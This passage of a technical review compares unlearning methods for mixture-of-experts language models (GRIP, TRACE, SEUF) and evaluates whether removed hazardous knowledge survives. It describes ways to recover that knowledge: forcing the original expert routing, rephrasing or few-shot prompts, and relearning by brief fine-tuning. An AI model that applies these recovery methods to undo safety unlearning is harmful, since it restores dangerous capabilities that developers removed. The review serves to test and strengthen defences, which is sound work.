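Here τ is expert j's selection margin on that token, and ε is a small safety margin against ties. Selected experts keep their scores, and the other experts' scores can't rise enough to displace them.

In the toy layer, a retain-set token has the hidden state (1, 0.5), and the router selects experts 1 and 2. If an unlearning update changed expert 2's row by (0, −0.5), its score would drop from 1.0 to 0.75, and expert 3, with a score of 0.9, would replace it. GRIP removes the update's component along (1, 0.5), which leaves (0.2, −0.4). This changes expert 2's score by 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, so it stays at 1.0.

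Expert 3 was not selected, and its margin is 0.1. If ε is 0.01, an update may raise its score by at most 0.09. Suppose the proposed unlearning update is (0.2, 0), which would raise the score by 0.2. GRIP subtracts just enough of the hidden state to meet the limit. This leaves an update of about (0.112, −0.044), which raises expert 3's score only to 0.99. An implementation has to remeasure the margin at every step, because if it kept using the original one, a second increase of 0.09 would take expert 3 past expert 2.

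A forget-set token with the hidden state (0.5, 1) is not protected. It also goes to experts 1 and 2, which score 1.75 and 1.25, while expert 3 scores 0.45. The permitted update (0.2, −0.4) lowers expert 2's score on this token by 0.3. After three such updates, expert 2 scores 0.35 and expert 3 replaces it, although the retain-set token still goes to experts 1 and 2. GRIP therefore allows the routing shortcut wherever forget-set hidden states point in directions that the retain set does not cover.

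Hidden states in Qwen3-30B-A3B have 2,048 dimensions, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that the retain-set tokens reaching any one expert typically span about 50 of them. The equality rule would then leave each router row free to change in about 2,000 dimensions. The shared router rows may also restrict rerouting of the forget set, depending on how much the two sets overlap within those 50 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues do not report this overlap.

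#### How GRIP enforces the rules, and what tighter rules do

Checking every retain-set token at every step would take too much computation, so GRIP applies the rules only to the retain tokens in the current batch. It enforces the equality rule with a single projection. For the margin rule, it samples tokens at random and corrects the update whenever one exceeds its limit, for up to about 100 rounds. Preservation is therefore approximate, and Zhu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for the whole run.

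They also tested stricter rules on Qwen3-30B-A3B with RMU. The table gives accuracies as percentages, and times relative to unrestricted training.

| Router rule | Forget accuracy | MMLU | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Fix every expert's score on retained text | 38 | 68 | 0.96 | 1.67 |
| Preserve selections on both sets | 31 | 64 | 0.96 | 2.10 |
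| Preserve selections on the retain set (GRIP) | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 1.71 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stricter rules leave the model too little freedom to forget. In the third row, where the router also had to preserve selections on the forget set, forget accuracy stayed seven points higher than under GRIP. This gap could also mean that some of GRIP's forgetting depends on rerouting the forget set, the shortcut GRIP was meant to prevent. However, their forced-routing test recovers little from GRIP models, which is evidence against a large effect.

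Zhu and colleagues also do not explain why a less constrained router is less affected by drifting hidden states than a frozen one. A frozen router satisfies both of GRIP's rules at every step, since its update is always zero, yet this drift reduced its routing stability to 0.57.

The margin rule might reverse some of the changes in expert selection. If the software compares current hidden states with the original selections, an expert that has displaced another has a negative margin, and the rule forces its score back down. No one has tested this. The experiments provide stronger evidence that GRIP works than they do for the proposed explanation of why.

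#### Repairing the router after unlearning

GRIP's second version lets unlearning run without limits and repairs the routers afterwards. It passes retain-set text through the original model and the unlearned one, and records the hidden states that reach each router. It then looks for a router that gives the new hidden states the same scores the original router gave the old ones.

In the toy layer, expert 3 displaced expert 2 when the token's hidden state changed from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.35). Changing expert 2's row from (0.5, 1.0) to (0.65, 1.0) would raise its score from 0.85 back to 1.0.

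For many tokens at once, the repair is a least-squares fit:

$$\Theta_{\text{new}} = \Theta X \tilde X^\top (\tilde X \tilde X^\top + \rho I)^{-1}$$

Θ is the original router, the columns of X and X̃ are the hidden states before and after unlearning, and ρ is a constant, 10⁻⁶, that keeps the calculation stable. Zhu and colleagues write the result as a correction to the unlearned router, but that router cancels out of the sum, so the repair discards every change that unlearning made to the router.

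Routing stability after the repair was 0.99 or 1.00, perhaps partly because the router had few hidden states to fit. Zhu and colleagues' memory estimate assumes 2,048 retain-set hidden states per layer, and each router row has 2,048 weights, so a nearly exact fit is usually possible. Stability on retained text left out of the fit would be more informative, though the MMLU scores suggest that the repaired routing does work on other text.

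The repair also indirectly checks how much knowledge the shortcut had hidden. If unlearning had mostly steered questions away from experts that still held the answers, restoring the routing should have brought some answers back. Forget accuracy after the repair was 25% to 28%, close to chance. This doesn't replace a direct test, because the repair was fitted only to retain-set text, and Zhu and colleagues ran every method until its forgetting roughly matched the baseline.

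#### What GRIP costs

Training within GRIP's constraints took 1.71 times as long as unrestricted training, while unrestricted training followed by the post-training repair took 1.21 times as long. On two H200 GPUs, the first repair took about 45 minutes. Later repairs of the same base model took about 8 minutes because the original hidden states can be reused. The constraints add little memory if the software stores only the directions that each expert's retain tokens span.

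Training every expert takes more memory than these ratios suggest, because AdamW keeps two extra numbers for each trained weight, or about 61 billion for Qwen3-30B-A3B. SEUF keeps almost none of these, and TRACE keeps them only for the selected experts.

### How to weight the retain data

TRACE freezes the router and every expert outside its selected set. It gives extra weight to retain-set tokens that reach the selected experts, to correct the mismatch in routing between the forget and retain sets.

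Take an expert that processes 30% of forget-set tokens and 2% of retain-set tokens. Giving those retain tokens a weight of 15 would raise their share to the equivalent of 30%. A token passes through many experts, however, so a weight chosen for one affects the others. TRACE therefore finds all the weights c_i together by minimising

$$\sum_{j \in E}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_{ij}\,c_i - p_j^f\Big)^2 + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - 1)^2, \qquad c_i \ge 1$$

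E is the set of selected experts, N is the number of retain tokens, and p_j^f is the fraction of forget-set tokens that reach expert j. M_ij is 1 if retain token i reaches expert j and 0 otherwise. The first term matches each expert's weighted retain frequency to its forget frequency. The second term keeps the weights near 1, and γ controls how strongly.

TRACE recalculates these weights for each batch and then uses them in the retain loss. On the MUSE books corpus, this raised the time per epoch by 5%, from 37.6 to 39.5 minutes.

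Anyone implementing TRACE should inspect the weights it produces. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$c_i = 1 + \frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{j \in E} M_{ij}\,(p_j^f - \tilde p_j^r)$$

whenever the sum is positive, where p̃_j^r is the weighted retain frequency. Suppose a batch has 8,000 retain tokens, and one of them reaches 50 selected experts whose forget frequencies are each 0.3 above their weighted retain frequencies. With γ = 1, its weight is only 1.002. Even with γ = 0.1 it is 1.02, far from the 15 in the example.

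Xie and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 10 and found that it made little difference, as one would expect if the weights barely moved. Either their software scales the second term differently from the published formula, or some of the reported benefit has another source.

Reweighting helped only slightly on WMDP. With gradient difference on Qwen1.5-MoE, selection had already raised MMLU by 34 points, and reweighting added only 0.9. With NPO, reweighting raised MMLU from 57.7% to 58.4%. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, the gains were about two points with either method, but average forget accuracy also rose, by 1.4 points with gradient difference and 2.1 with NPO, so part of the gain may reflect less forgetting.

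TRACE also raises the total weight of the retain data, because no token's weight can fall below 1. A useful control would raise the ordinary retain coefficient λ by the same average amount. If MMLU scores improved as much as they do with TRACE, matching the weights to individual experts would be unnecessary.

The result on the books corpus is stronger, although the methods ran for different lengths of time. Xie and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning step because Qwen3-30B-A3B already contained knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100.

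| Method | Verbatim text to forget | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 15.9 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| Gradient difference | 6.9 | 36.5 | 57.2 |
| SEUF | 0.3 | 11.4 | 55.5 |
| ESFT | 0.0 | 26.6 | 58.7 |
| TRACE | 0.0 | 10.7 | 66.0 |

TRACE has the best score on all three measures. But it trained for two epochs and the others for one, so it had more time to forget the books and to learn the retain set, a fan encyclopaedia about the same stories. Selection alone reduced the knowledge score to 7.4, and adding reweighting raised it slightly, which means it weakened the forgetting.

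Gradient difference with curated retain text did about as well as TRACE, so choosing better retain text is an alternative to reweighting it. A developer who can collect harmless text close to the forget topic should probably do that first. TRACE is more useful when no such text exists.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

A method can preserve more of a model's general ability because it has removed less of the target knowledge. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained each method until its forget accuracy roughly matched that of the unrestricted baseline. The table shows MMLU scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with forget accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions in brackets, both as percentages. The model scored about 70% on MMLU before unlearning.

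| Base method | Unrestricted | SEUF, as Zhu and colleagues ran it | GRIP, limits during training | GRIP, repair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 32 (26) | 44 (27) | 51 (24) | 55 (26) |
| KL | 35 (28) | 49 (25) | 58 (27) | 59 (26) |
| NPO | 48 (33) | 53 (34) | 62 (29) | 59 (25) |
| RMU | 35 (26) | 58 (25) | 65 (24) | 66 (28) |

GRIP has the higher MMLU score in every row, and most of the gaps are too large to be explained by small differences in forgetting. With NPO, the forgetting levels could not be matched because neither the unrestricted run nor SEUF could get below 33%. This mismatch puts GRIP at a disadvantage because it forgot more, yet it still kept more general ability. Differences of less than about two points between single runs, such as the one between the two versions with RMU, are weak evidence of which is better.

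RMU is a better base method for GRIP than gradient difference. On the MUSE news corpus, when combined with GRIP's limits, RMU removed nearly all verbatim text and knowledge, and usefulness (C4) was 40.5, compared with 14.2 without the limits. With gradient difference, usefulness never exceeded 11.4 under any router rule.

Zhu and colleagues also compare these scores with a dense baseline and conclude that GRIP nearly closes the gap. The dense results come from earlier papers on other models, Zephyr-7B for WMDP and LLaMA-2-7B for MUSE, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture. The WMDP comparison also lists 70% on MMLU for the dense model, which is puzzling because Li, Pan and colleagues measured only about 58% for Zephyr-7B before any unlearning.

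Scores from different papers on MoE unlearning cannot be compared directly either. Zhuang and colleagues measured 59.8% on MMLU for Qwen1.5-MoE before unlearning, while Zhu and colleagues measured 61% or 63% for the same model after unlearning with GRIP. GRIP almost certainly did not increase the model's knowledge. Zhu and colleagues included a few worked examples in the prompt, which usually raises scores, and Zhuang and colleagues included none.

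The papers also differ in their stopping rules. Zhuang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best balance of forgetting and MMLU score. Xie and colleagues trained each method for a set number of steps, from 100 for SEUF to 300 for TRACE. They also used a chat version of DeepSeek and usually averaged the forget score over two subjects instead of one. Methods can be compared safely only if one team ran them on the same model and they reached similar forget accuracies.

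Two other teams have run SEUF, and in both cases it preserved more general ability than unrestricted training. These results give some independent support to its basic idea of restricting which experts train, although one team may have changed the penalty and the other doubled the learning rate. No other team seems to have replicated GRIP or TRACE, and no published experiment compares the two directly.

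### Other methods for sparse models

GRIP controls the router but lets the experts change freely, so hidden states can still drift. *MoEEdit* (2026), a method for editing facts in MoE models, instead limits how the experts can change. It collects the internal activations that each expert produces on prompts where the model's behaviour should stay the same. It then removes any part of an expert's update that would change the output for those activations. If the outputs stay the same, later routers receive the same hidden states and should select the same experts.

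This addresses the drift that makes freezing the router ineffective. But correcting a few facts requires much smaller changes than removing a subject, and tight limits might keep the model from forgetting enough, as happened with the strictest router rule above. *MoEEdit* shares an author with GRIP, so its results are not independent support for preserving routing.

*From Facts to Personas* (2026) proposes RoleMoE, a method for unlearning a role that a model can play. Its router receives the text and a vector describing the role. Initial training separates the roles across experts, and the router's weights then concentrate the forget gradient on the experts for the unwanted role. The paper reports stable routing and little change in expert features on the retention set. A developer has to build this structure before unlearning starts, so the method does not suit an ordinary model that already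 mixes the concept with others.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) also prepares the model in advance by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can later delete. Deletion removes most of that knowledge, and a light RMU run then cleans up the rest, so the method still uses ordinary unlearning.

### Which method to try first

For most existing models, a sensible first attempt is to train only the outlier experts, with the router frozen and an ordinary retain loss. This is simple, and selecting experts accounted for most of TRACE's benefit on WMDP. GRIP is worth the extra work if the developer plans to release the weights, because it can change every expert that might hold the knowledge. It is also worth using if the forget set is too small to rank experts reliably.

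These choices are based on a few experiments, most of them run only once, with models of up to 45 billion parameters. A developer working on a larger model should treat them as an initial order in which to test the methods.

| Forget set | Retain data | Compute | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad topic, about 100,000 tokens or more | General text only | Enough to train a selected group of experts | Gradient difference or NPO on the outlier experts, then TRACE's reweighting if MMLU falls | Whether the retain weights really differ from 1 |
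| Broad topic, about 100,000 tokens or more | Harmless text on neighbouring subjects | Enough to train a selected group of experts | Gradient difference or NPO on the outlier experts, with the ordinary retain loss | Accuracy on those neighbouring subjects |
| Facts about named people, with a stable expert ranking | Little or none | Very limited | SEUF with gradient ascent | Whether other experts still hold the facts |
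| Too small for a stable expert ranking | A varied sample of general text | Enough to train every expert, plus about 70% more time | RMU with GRIP's limits during training | Forget accuracy on questions outside the forget set |
| Any size, in a model whose weights will be released | A varied sample of general text | Enough to train every expert, plus about 70% more time | RMU with GRIP's limits during training | Routing overlap on the forget set as well as the retain set |
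| Several forget sets or losses to compare on one model | One fixed sample of general text | Enough to train every expert, plus about 20% more time | RMU or NPO, followed by GRIP's repair | Routing stability on retained text left out of the fit |

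## Testing whether the knowledge can be reached with the weights unchanged

An unlearned model that scores 25% on four-choice questions may have lost the answers, or it may still hold them and fail to use them. An evaluator can look for surviving answers without further training by changing either which experts process a question or the text of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues ran both kinds of test after ordinary unlearning, after SEUF and after GRIP.

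### How forced routing works

Forced routing makes an unlearned model process a question with the experts that the original model would have used. Zhu and colleagues call this Expert Forcing and run it in five steps.

1. Take a forget-set question for which unlearning changed the selected experts.
2. Run the question through the original model and record which experts it uses.
3. Run the question through the unlearned model, overriding its routers so that the recorded experts process the text.
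4. Check whether the model now picks the right answer.
5. After the last question, subtract the unlearned model's normal accuracy from its accuracy under forced routing. The difference is the recovery rate.

In the toy layer from the beginning of the report, the original model sent the token to experts 1 and 2, and the layer returned 5.6. Suppose unlearning lowers expert 2's score from 1.0 to 0.85, so that expert 3 replaces it and the output drops to 0.5. Forcing the token back to experts 1 and 2 raises the output to 5.4, because expert 2 still returns 10. If unlearning had also changed expert 2 to return −9, forcing would give only 0.9.

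A clear rise in accuracy means the unlearned weights still hold information the model doesn't use under its own routing. It doesn't show where that information is, because the answer also depends on attention and on the experts the model never stopped using. The displaced experts may only supply a step that the rest of the model depends on.

The published procedure specifies which experts to force but not how much weight each one gets. If the routing weights come from the unlearned router's scores, an expert with a very low score contributes little even when forced. If expert 2's score had fallen to −2, its weight would be 0.02 and the layer would return 4.1. Reusing the original model's routing weights as well would restore the full 5.6. An evaluator should run both versions, because the first can miss knowledge in an expert to which the unlearned router gives a very low score.

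The test requires control over every router and access to both models, which ordinary users don't have. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a worst-case diagnostic, not a realistic threat to a deployed model.

### What forced routing recovered

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to Qwen3-30B-A3B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They tested RMU alone (ordinary unlearning), RMU with SEUF, which trains one expert, and RMU with GRIP's limits on router updates during training. The last column of the table gives the forced score corrected for guessing, as explained below.

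| Unlearning | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy under forced routing (%) | Recovery rate (points) | Answers known under forced routing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 37 | 11 | 16 |
| SEUF | 25 | 33 | 8 | 11 |
| GRIP | 24 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

The paper gives the first recovery rate as 11% and in one place describes it as the fraction of forgotten questions recovered. But its appendix defines the rate as a difference between two accuracies, so the 11% is 11 percentage points of accuracy, not a share of the lost knowledge.

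A model that knows a fraction q of the answers and guesses the rest among four options has an expected accuracy of

$$a = q + \frac{1-q}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

At 37% accuracy, q is 0.16, compared with about 0.01 at the normal accuracy of 26%. Forced routing therefore gave the model answers to roughly 15% of the questions. This is more than the 11-point rise in accuracy because the model would already have guessed a quarter of those answers correctly.

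How much of the original knowledge this represents depends on the original model's score on the same questions, which Zhu et al. don't report. Scores for other models give a rough range. Zhuang et al. and Xie et al. both measured about 42% for Qwen1.5-MoE, and Li et al. measured 42.9% for the dense model Zephyr-7B. Mixtral-8×7B, which scored 52.3% in Zhuang et al.'s tests, is probably the best guide because its MMLU score (68.9%) is close to that of Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 70%).

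| Assumed original accuracy (%) | Answers known originally (%) | Share reachable after ordinary unlearning (%) | Share reachable after SEUF (%) | Share reachable after GRIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 23 | 71 | 47 | 12 |
| 52 | 36 | 44 | 30 | 7 |
| 60 | 47 | 34 | 23 | 6 |

If the original model scored about 52%, forced routing after ordinary unlearning reached nearly half of what the model had known about the topic. The 52% is a guess, and running the original model on the test questions would give the actual score.

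Some of the recovered answers may be harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge would therefore score above 25%. The paper estimates that Gemma 2 9B, which scored 58% before unlearning, would score about 30%. A model that answered every harmless question correctly and guessed the rest would score 37%, the same as the forced score after ordinary unlearning. Forced routing is unlikely to have brought back all the harmless answers and none of the dangerous ones, but scoring the two kinds of question separately would show whether it did.

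#### General damage

RMU alone also lowered the model's MMLU score from about 70% to 35%, so part of the 11 points could come from restored general ability. The original experts might help the model read a question and compare four options on any topic. Forcing the model to use them on MMLU questions would have measured this effect, but Zhu and colleagues did not run that test.

Their router repair is weak evidence against this explanation, because after RMU it restored most of the lost MMLU score but few answers about cybersecurity. However, the repaired model may have gone through more unlearning than the baseline.

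General damage to the model can also make the test miss knowledge. The model kept only about a fifth of its MMLU advantage over guessing. If forced routing leaves much of that damage in place, the experts may hold knowledge that the rest of the model can no longer use to choose the correct answer. The 16% is therefore not an upper limit on what the weights contain.

#### Question sets and chance

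Zhu and colleagues include only questions whose routing changed, since forced routing has no effect on the others. But each method changes the routing of different questions, so the three forced scores may come from different sets. The normal accuracies in their table match those they report for the whole benchmark. If they measured normal accuracy on the full benchmark, the recovery rate compares forced accuracy on some questions with normal accuracy on all of them. Suppose the questions with changed routing are slightly easier and the model answers 30% of them correctly under normal routing. A forced score of 37% would then mean a recovery of 7 points instead of 11.

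The mismatch may be small if one changed expert in one layer is enough to include a question, because nearly every question would then probably qualify. Even at a routing stability of 0.96, which GRIP reached on retained text, about 8 of a token's 384 expert selections change. With a stricter rule, the sets could differ a lot. Zhu and colleagues don't report the rule or the number of questions.

They also report no margins of error. According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), WMDP has 1,987 cybersecurity questions. If the test used all of them, the standard error of a recovery rate would be roughly 1.4 points, so random variation in the choice of questions could hardly explain recoveries of 11 and 8 points. GRIP's 3-point recovery would be about two standard errors above zero, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as within the noise. With 500 questions, the standard error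 would be nearly 3 points, and their description would fit. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which could add a point or two.

### Training one expert or all of them

SEUF and GRIP differ in how many experts they train and in how they control the router. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran all four combinations on Qwen3-30B-A3B with RMU. Accuracies are percentages.

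| Control of the router | Experts trained | Forget accuracy | MMLU | Routing stability | Recovery rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | One (SEUF) | 25 | 58 | 0.89 | 8 |
| Penalty | All | 26 | 47 | 0.88 | 7 |
| Hard limits | One | 27 | 60 | 0.96 | 7 |
| Hard limits | All (GRIP) | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 3 |

Forced routing recovered only 3 points when hard limits on the router were combined with training all the experts, and 7 or 8 points in the other three combinations. Either change alone reduced recovery by one point. Zhu and colleagues explain that training every expert makes the routing drift further unless something holds it in place, and that hard limits do little if unlearning can change only one expert.

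This seems to contradict Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that it is best to unlearn a single expert, but they compared MMLU scores at similar forget accuracies and never forced the router to use the original experts. By their measure, the two studies agree when the router is controlled only by a penalty. In the table above, training one expert under a penalty left MMLU at 58%, while training all of them left it at 47% and reduced recovery by only one more point. With hard limits, training all the experts gave better results on both MMLU and recovery. The advice to train one expert therefore depends on how a developer controls the router and on whether hidden knowledge counts as a failure.

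The table provides only weak evidence that the two changes interact. Training all the experts lowered recovery by 1 point under a penalty and by 4 under hard limits, a difference of 3 points. If the test used all 1,987 questions and the errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 3 points. The low recovery rate for GRIP is better supported because it is about 4 points below the average of the other three combinations. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the pattern holds.

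Forced routing also revealed rerouting that the routing stability score did not show. With hard limits and one trained expert, stability on retained text was 0.96, yet forcing the original experts raised forget accuracy from 27% to 34%. Accuracy could rise only if unlearning had changed which experts were selected for those questions, so the limits had protected routing on retained text but not on the forget topic, as the earlier calculation with the toy layer suggested.

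#### Why a low recovery rate does not prove erasure

The SEUF result shows that forced routing can miss much of the knowledge still in the weights. SEUF changes one of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and leaves the other 6,143 unchanged, so any knowledge stored in them is still there. Yet forcing the model to use the experts it originally selected raised accuracy only to 33%. If the original model scored around 52%, well over half of its advantage over guessing was still missing.

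As with SEUF's results on RWKU, the likely reason is that the trained expert's altered output disrupts answers that other experts could still support. Forcing the original routing can't remove this disruption because the original model used the trained expert more than any other on this topic, so text is sent back to it.

An evaluator could check this by forcing the original expert selections while setting the trained expert's output to zero. Making the same change in the original model would show how many answers are lost because that expert is missing. If the unlearned model gained many correct answers with this change, the knowledge would have remained in the other experts.

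The same doubt applies to GRIP. Its recovery rate of 3 points is consistent with both erasure and a model whose altered experts disrupt the answers along the original route. Since GRIP changes all the experts, switching off one of them would not show which explanation is correct.

### Changing only the prompt

Zhu and colleagues also tried changing the prompt without changing the routers. In one test they put five worked examples before each question, and in another they rephrased the questions in a different style. The recovery rate in the next table is the average rise in accuracy across the two tests.

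| Unlearning | Normal accuracy (%) | With worked examples (%) | With rephrasing (%) | Recovery rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 38 | 37 | 11.5 |
| SEUF | 25 | 33 | 34 | 8.5 |
| GRIP | 24 | 28 | 29 | 4.5 |
| Dense model | 25 | 27 | 28 | 2.5 |

In all three MoE models, changing the prompt recovered slightly more correct answers than forced routing did. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are evidence against treating forced routing as a worst case. A user who can only type prompts might get as many extra correct answers as an evaluator who overrides every router. The prompt tests are therefore more urgent for a developer who offers the model through a website and keeps the weights private.

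One explanation is that the new prompts made the routers select the original experts again. Routers choose experts based on hidden states, which change with different wording or added examples. Adversarial inputs can also influence routing.

Similar totals are not enough to establish this, however, because the two tests may have recovered correct answers to different questions. The dense model gained 2.5 points without a router, so prompts can also raise accuracy in ways that don't involve routing. Worked examples show the answer format, which could help a damaged model with multiple-choice questions on any subject. Both tests would be expected to rank the three methods in the same order, as they did, because a method that leaves more knowledge in the weights should do worse on almost any test of hidden knowledge.

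An evaluator could test directly whether reselection explains the gains by recording the routing during the prompt tests. For each question, they would compare the experts selected when the model answers with those the original model selected at the same point. If reselection is the explanation, the gains should be concentrated in the questions where the overlap increased. They should also largely disappear in a stronger test that changes the prompt but keeps the normal selections fixed.

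Zhu and colleagues conclude that GRIP resists these prompts about as well as dense models do. The gap is only two points, but they do not explain why the dense model has a normal accuracy of 25% here when the dense baseline in their main results scores 28%. They also do not report how the original MoE model responds to the same prompts. If worked examples raise its score by several points too, part of the recovery is an ordinary effect of prompting rather than a sign of knowledge left behind by unlearning.

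#### Optimised prompts on facts about people

Zhuang and colleagues found that automatically optimised prompts did not recover knowledge that SEUF had been used to remove. They applied SEUF with gradient ascent to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then optimised a separate prompt against the unlearned model for each of 400 RWKU samples about famous people. Optimising each prompt took about an hour on an A100 GPU. The RWKU score, which would be zero after complete forgetting, was 0.01 both with and without the prompts.

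Zhuang and colleagues also recorded the routing. The prompts lowered the trained expert's affinity score, but that expert still ranked first in its layer. They take this as a sign that SEUF keeps expert selection stable even under such prompts.

The result doesn't contradict the 8.5 points that Zhu and colleagues recovered from SEUF with simpler prompts, because the two experiments used different models, base methods and forget sets. WMDP is also multiple choice, so a model that retains only a little of the knowledge can still pick the right answer from four options, while RWKU requires the model to produce the answer in its own words. The optimisation was also designed to make the model start answering, which does not necessarily help it recall the right name or date. Zhuang and colleagues scored only outputs that contained a particular keyword, and they do not say how many did.

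When routing is stable, the router keeps selecting the trained expert, which can keep disrupting answers that other experts could support. The optimised prompts never stopped the router from selecting that expert, so their failure is little evidence of what the other experts hold.

### Routes that forced routing does not test

Forced routing tests only the route that the original router would have chosen. Unlearning has changed both the experts and the hidden states that reach them, so the model might now answer more questions correctly with a different selection of experts, even if forced routing gives a recovery rate of zero.

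Even in a model that has not been through unlearning, the original route is often not the best one. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) used correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard maths problems. For each token, they compared the router's selection in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight experts, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest scores. They kept every weight fixed and compared the sets by the probability that the model gave to the next token of the correct solution.

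On most tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered. For 6.9% of tokens, the alternative sets gave the correct token an average probability of 50% or less. On these tokens, the router's selection gave it 40.2%, while the best alternative gave it 60.6%. The router's selection was the best of the 33 sets less than 1% of the time. The gap between the router's selection and the best alternative was about as large on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Hu and colleagues also improved factual answers by changing the selected experts, using Counterfactual Routing.

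An evaluator could recover less than these gaps suggest, because Yoon and colleagues identified the best alternative after seeing which token was correct. They also changed one layer at a time, whereas forced routing changes selections throughout the model.

Searching for better routes in an unlearned model carries the same risk. A model that guesses independently among four options on each of ten routes will get the right answer on at least one route for 94% of questions. An evaluator should choose the routes using half of the questions and measure accuracy on the other half. Forced routing avoids this problem because the original model determines the route before anyone checks the answer.

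A few additional runs, with the same questions and unchanged weights, would make a forced-routing result much easier to interpret.

| Additional run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Original model, normal routing | How much knowledge there was to recover |
| Unlearned model, original experts, MMLU questions | How much forced routing repairs general ability |
| Unlearned model, random sets of high-scoring experts | Whether other changes of route raise accuracy as much |
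| Unlearned model, original experts and original router weights | Whether low weights had silenced the forced experts |
| Original model, with worked examples or rephrasing | How much the new prompts help without any unlearning |

The random sets of experts should differ from the model's normal selections by about as many experts as the original selections do. Otherwise the control would disturb the model more or less than forced routing does. If accuracy stays near 25% with the random sets but rises to 37% with the original experts, the rise depends on those particular experts and not just on a change in routing.

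So far, forced-routing results cover only one model, one subject and one base method. Gradient difference would be useful to test next because it disrupted routing on retained text more than RMU did and may leave more knowledge in displaced experts. Zhu and colleagues did not force the original experts in models treated with GRIP's repair. This test is more important for the repair than for the version with limits during training, because the repair lets unlearning reroute the forget set freely and then restores routing only for retained text.

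## Testing whether further training brings the knowledge back

A model can pass every prompt test and still regain removed knowledge after a little more training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw this in dense models whose accuracy had collapsed after unlearning. Brief fine-tuning restored the accuracy, but adversarial prompts and prompts with five examples from the forget set did not. Unlike prompting, training changes the weights. If the weights block an answer that the model still holds, training can remove the block, and this may take far fewer examples than teaching the answer from scratch.

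Someone may do this training on purpose. It could also happen by accident, when a developer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated task.

### The relearning test and its control

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model and measure how much of its forget-set accuracy returns. The training data can be part of the forget set, retained text from the same field, or unrelated text. Xu and colleagues limited the training data to the size of the forget set. Accuracy returned fastest with forget-set data and more slowly with the other two.

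A rise in accuracy does not prove that knowledge survived, because training also teaches. The proper control is a model that never saw the forget set, trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The evidence of survival is the gap

$$G(t) = A_U(t) - A_C(t)$$

where A_U(t) is the unlearned model's forget-set accuracy after t steps and A_C(t) the control's. Suppose both models start at 30%, and after 50 steps the unlearned model reaches 65% and the control 40%. The unlearned model gained 35 points, but the control gained 10 from the data alone, so only 25 points suggest that something survived.

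Unlearning can also damage a model in ways that change how fast it learns. The evaluator can create a second control to match this damage by unlearning some other topic from the model that never saw the forget set.

If the knowledge came from fine-tuning, the developer can make the control by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. If it came from pretraining, the control would need a second pretraining run. A substitute that takes less compute is to teach the unlearned model invented facts of the same kind and length. If the model relearns the real facts in fewer steps than it learns the invented ones, some trace of the real facts probably survived, provided that they are no easier to guess.

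### Evidence from dense models

Xu and colleagues made 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a dense model, using computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. They then fine-tuned it on all the forget data. One of their unlearning methods, random labels, trains the model to give random answers on the forget set. The table shows accuracies as percentages.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
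|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9 | – | 65.5 | – |
| Gradient ascent, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Random labels, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| Random labels, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| NPO, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |

After unlearning, the two runs with random labels had forget accuracy of 0.1% and 0.0%, but relearning raised one to 80.8% and the other to only 4.3%. Accuracy after unlearning therefore doesn't show how much a model can recover. In the runs that did not recover, the model's performance on everything else was ruined too.

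Recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, because the relearning data contained the same texts as the test. Accuracy on the retain set is more informative. After gradient ascent, training on forget-set text alone raised it from 6.2% to 65.0%, so most of the model's ability on that set must still have been in the weights. But the accuracy presumably measures next-token prediction, which a model can do well on abstracts it has never seen. The model may therefore have kept a general skill with such text rather than the content of particular documents.

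After a single unlearning request, there was often little to recover. Random labels had lowered forget accuracy by less than five points, so its return to about 77% is very weak evidence that further training brings the knowledge back.

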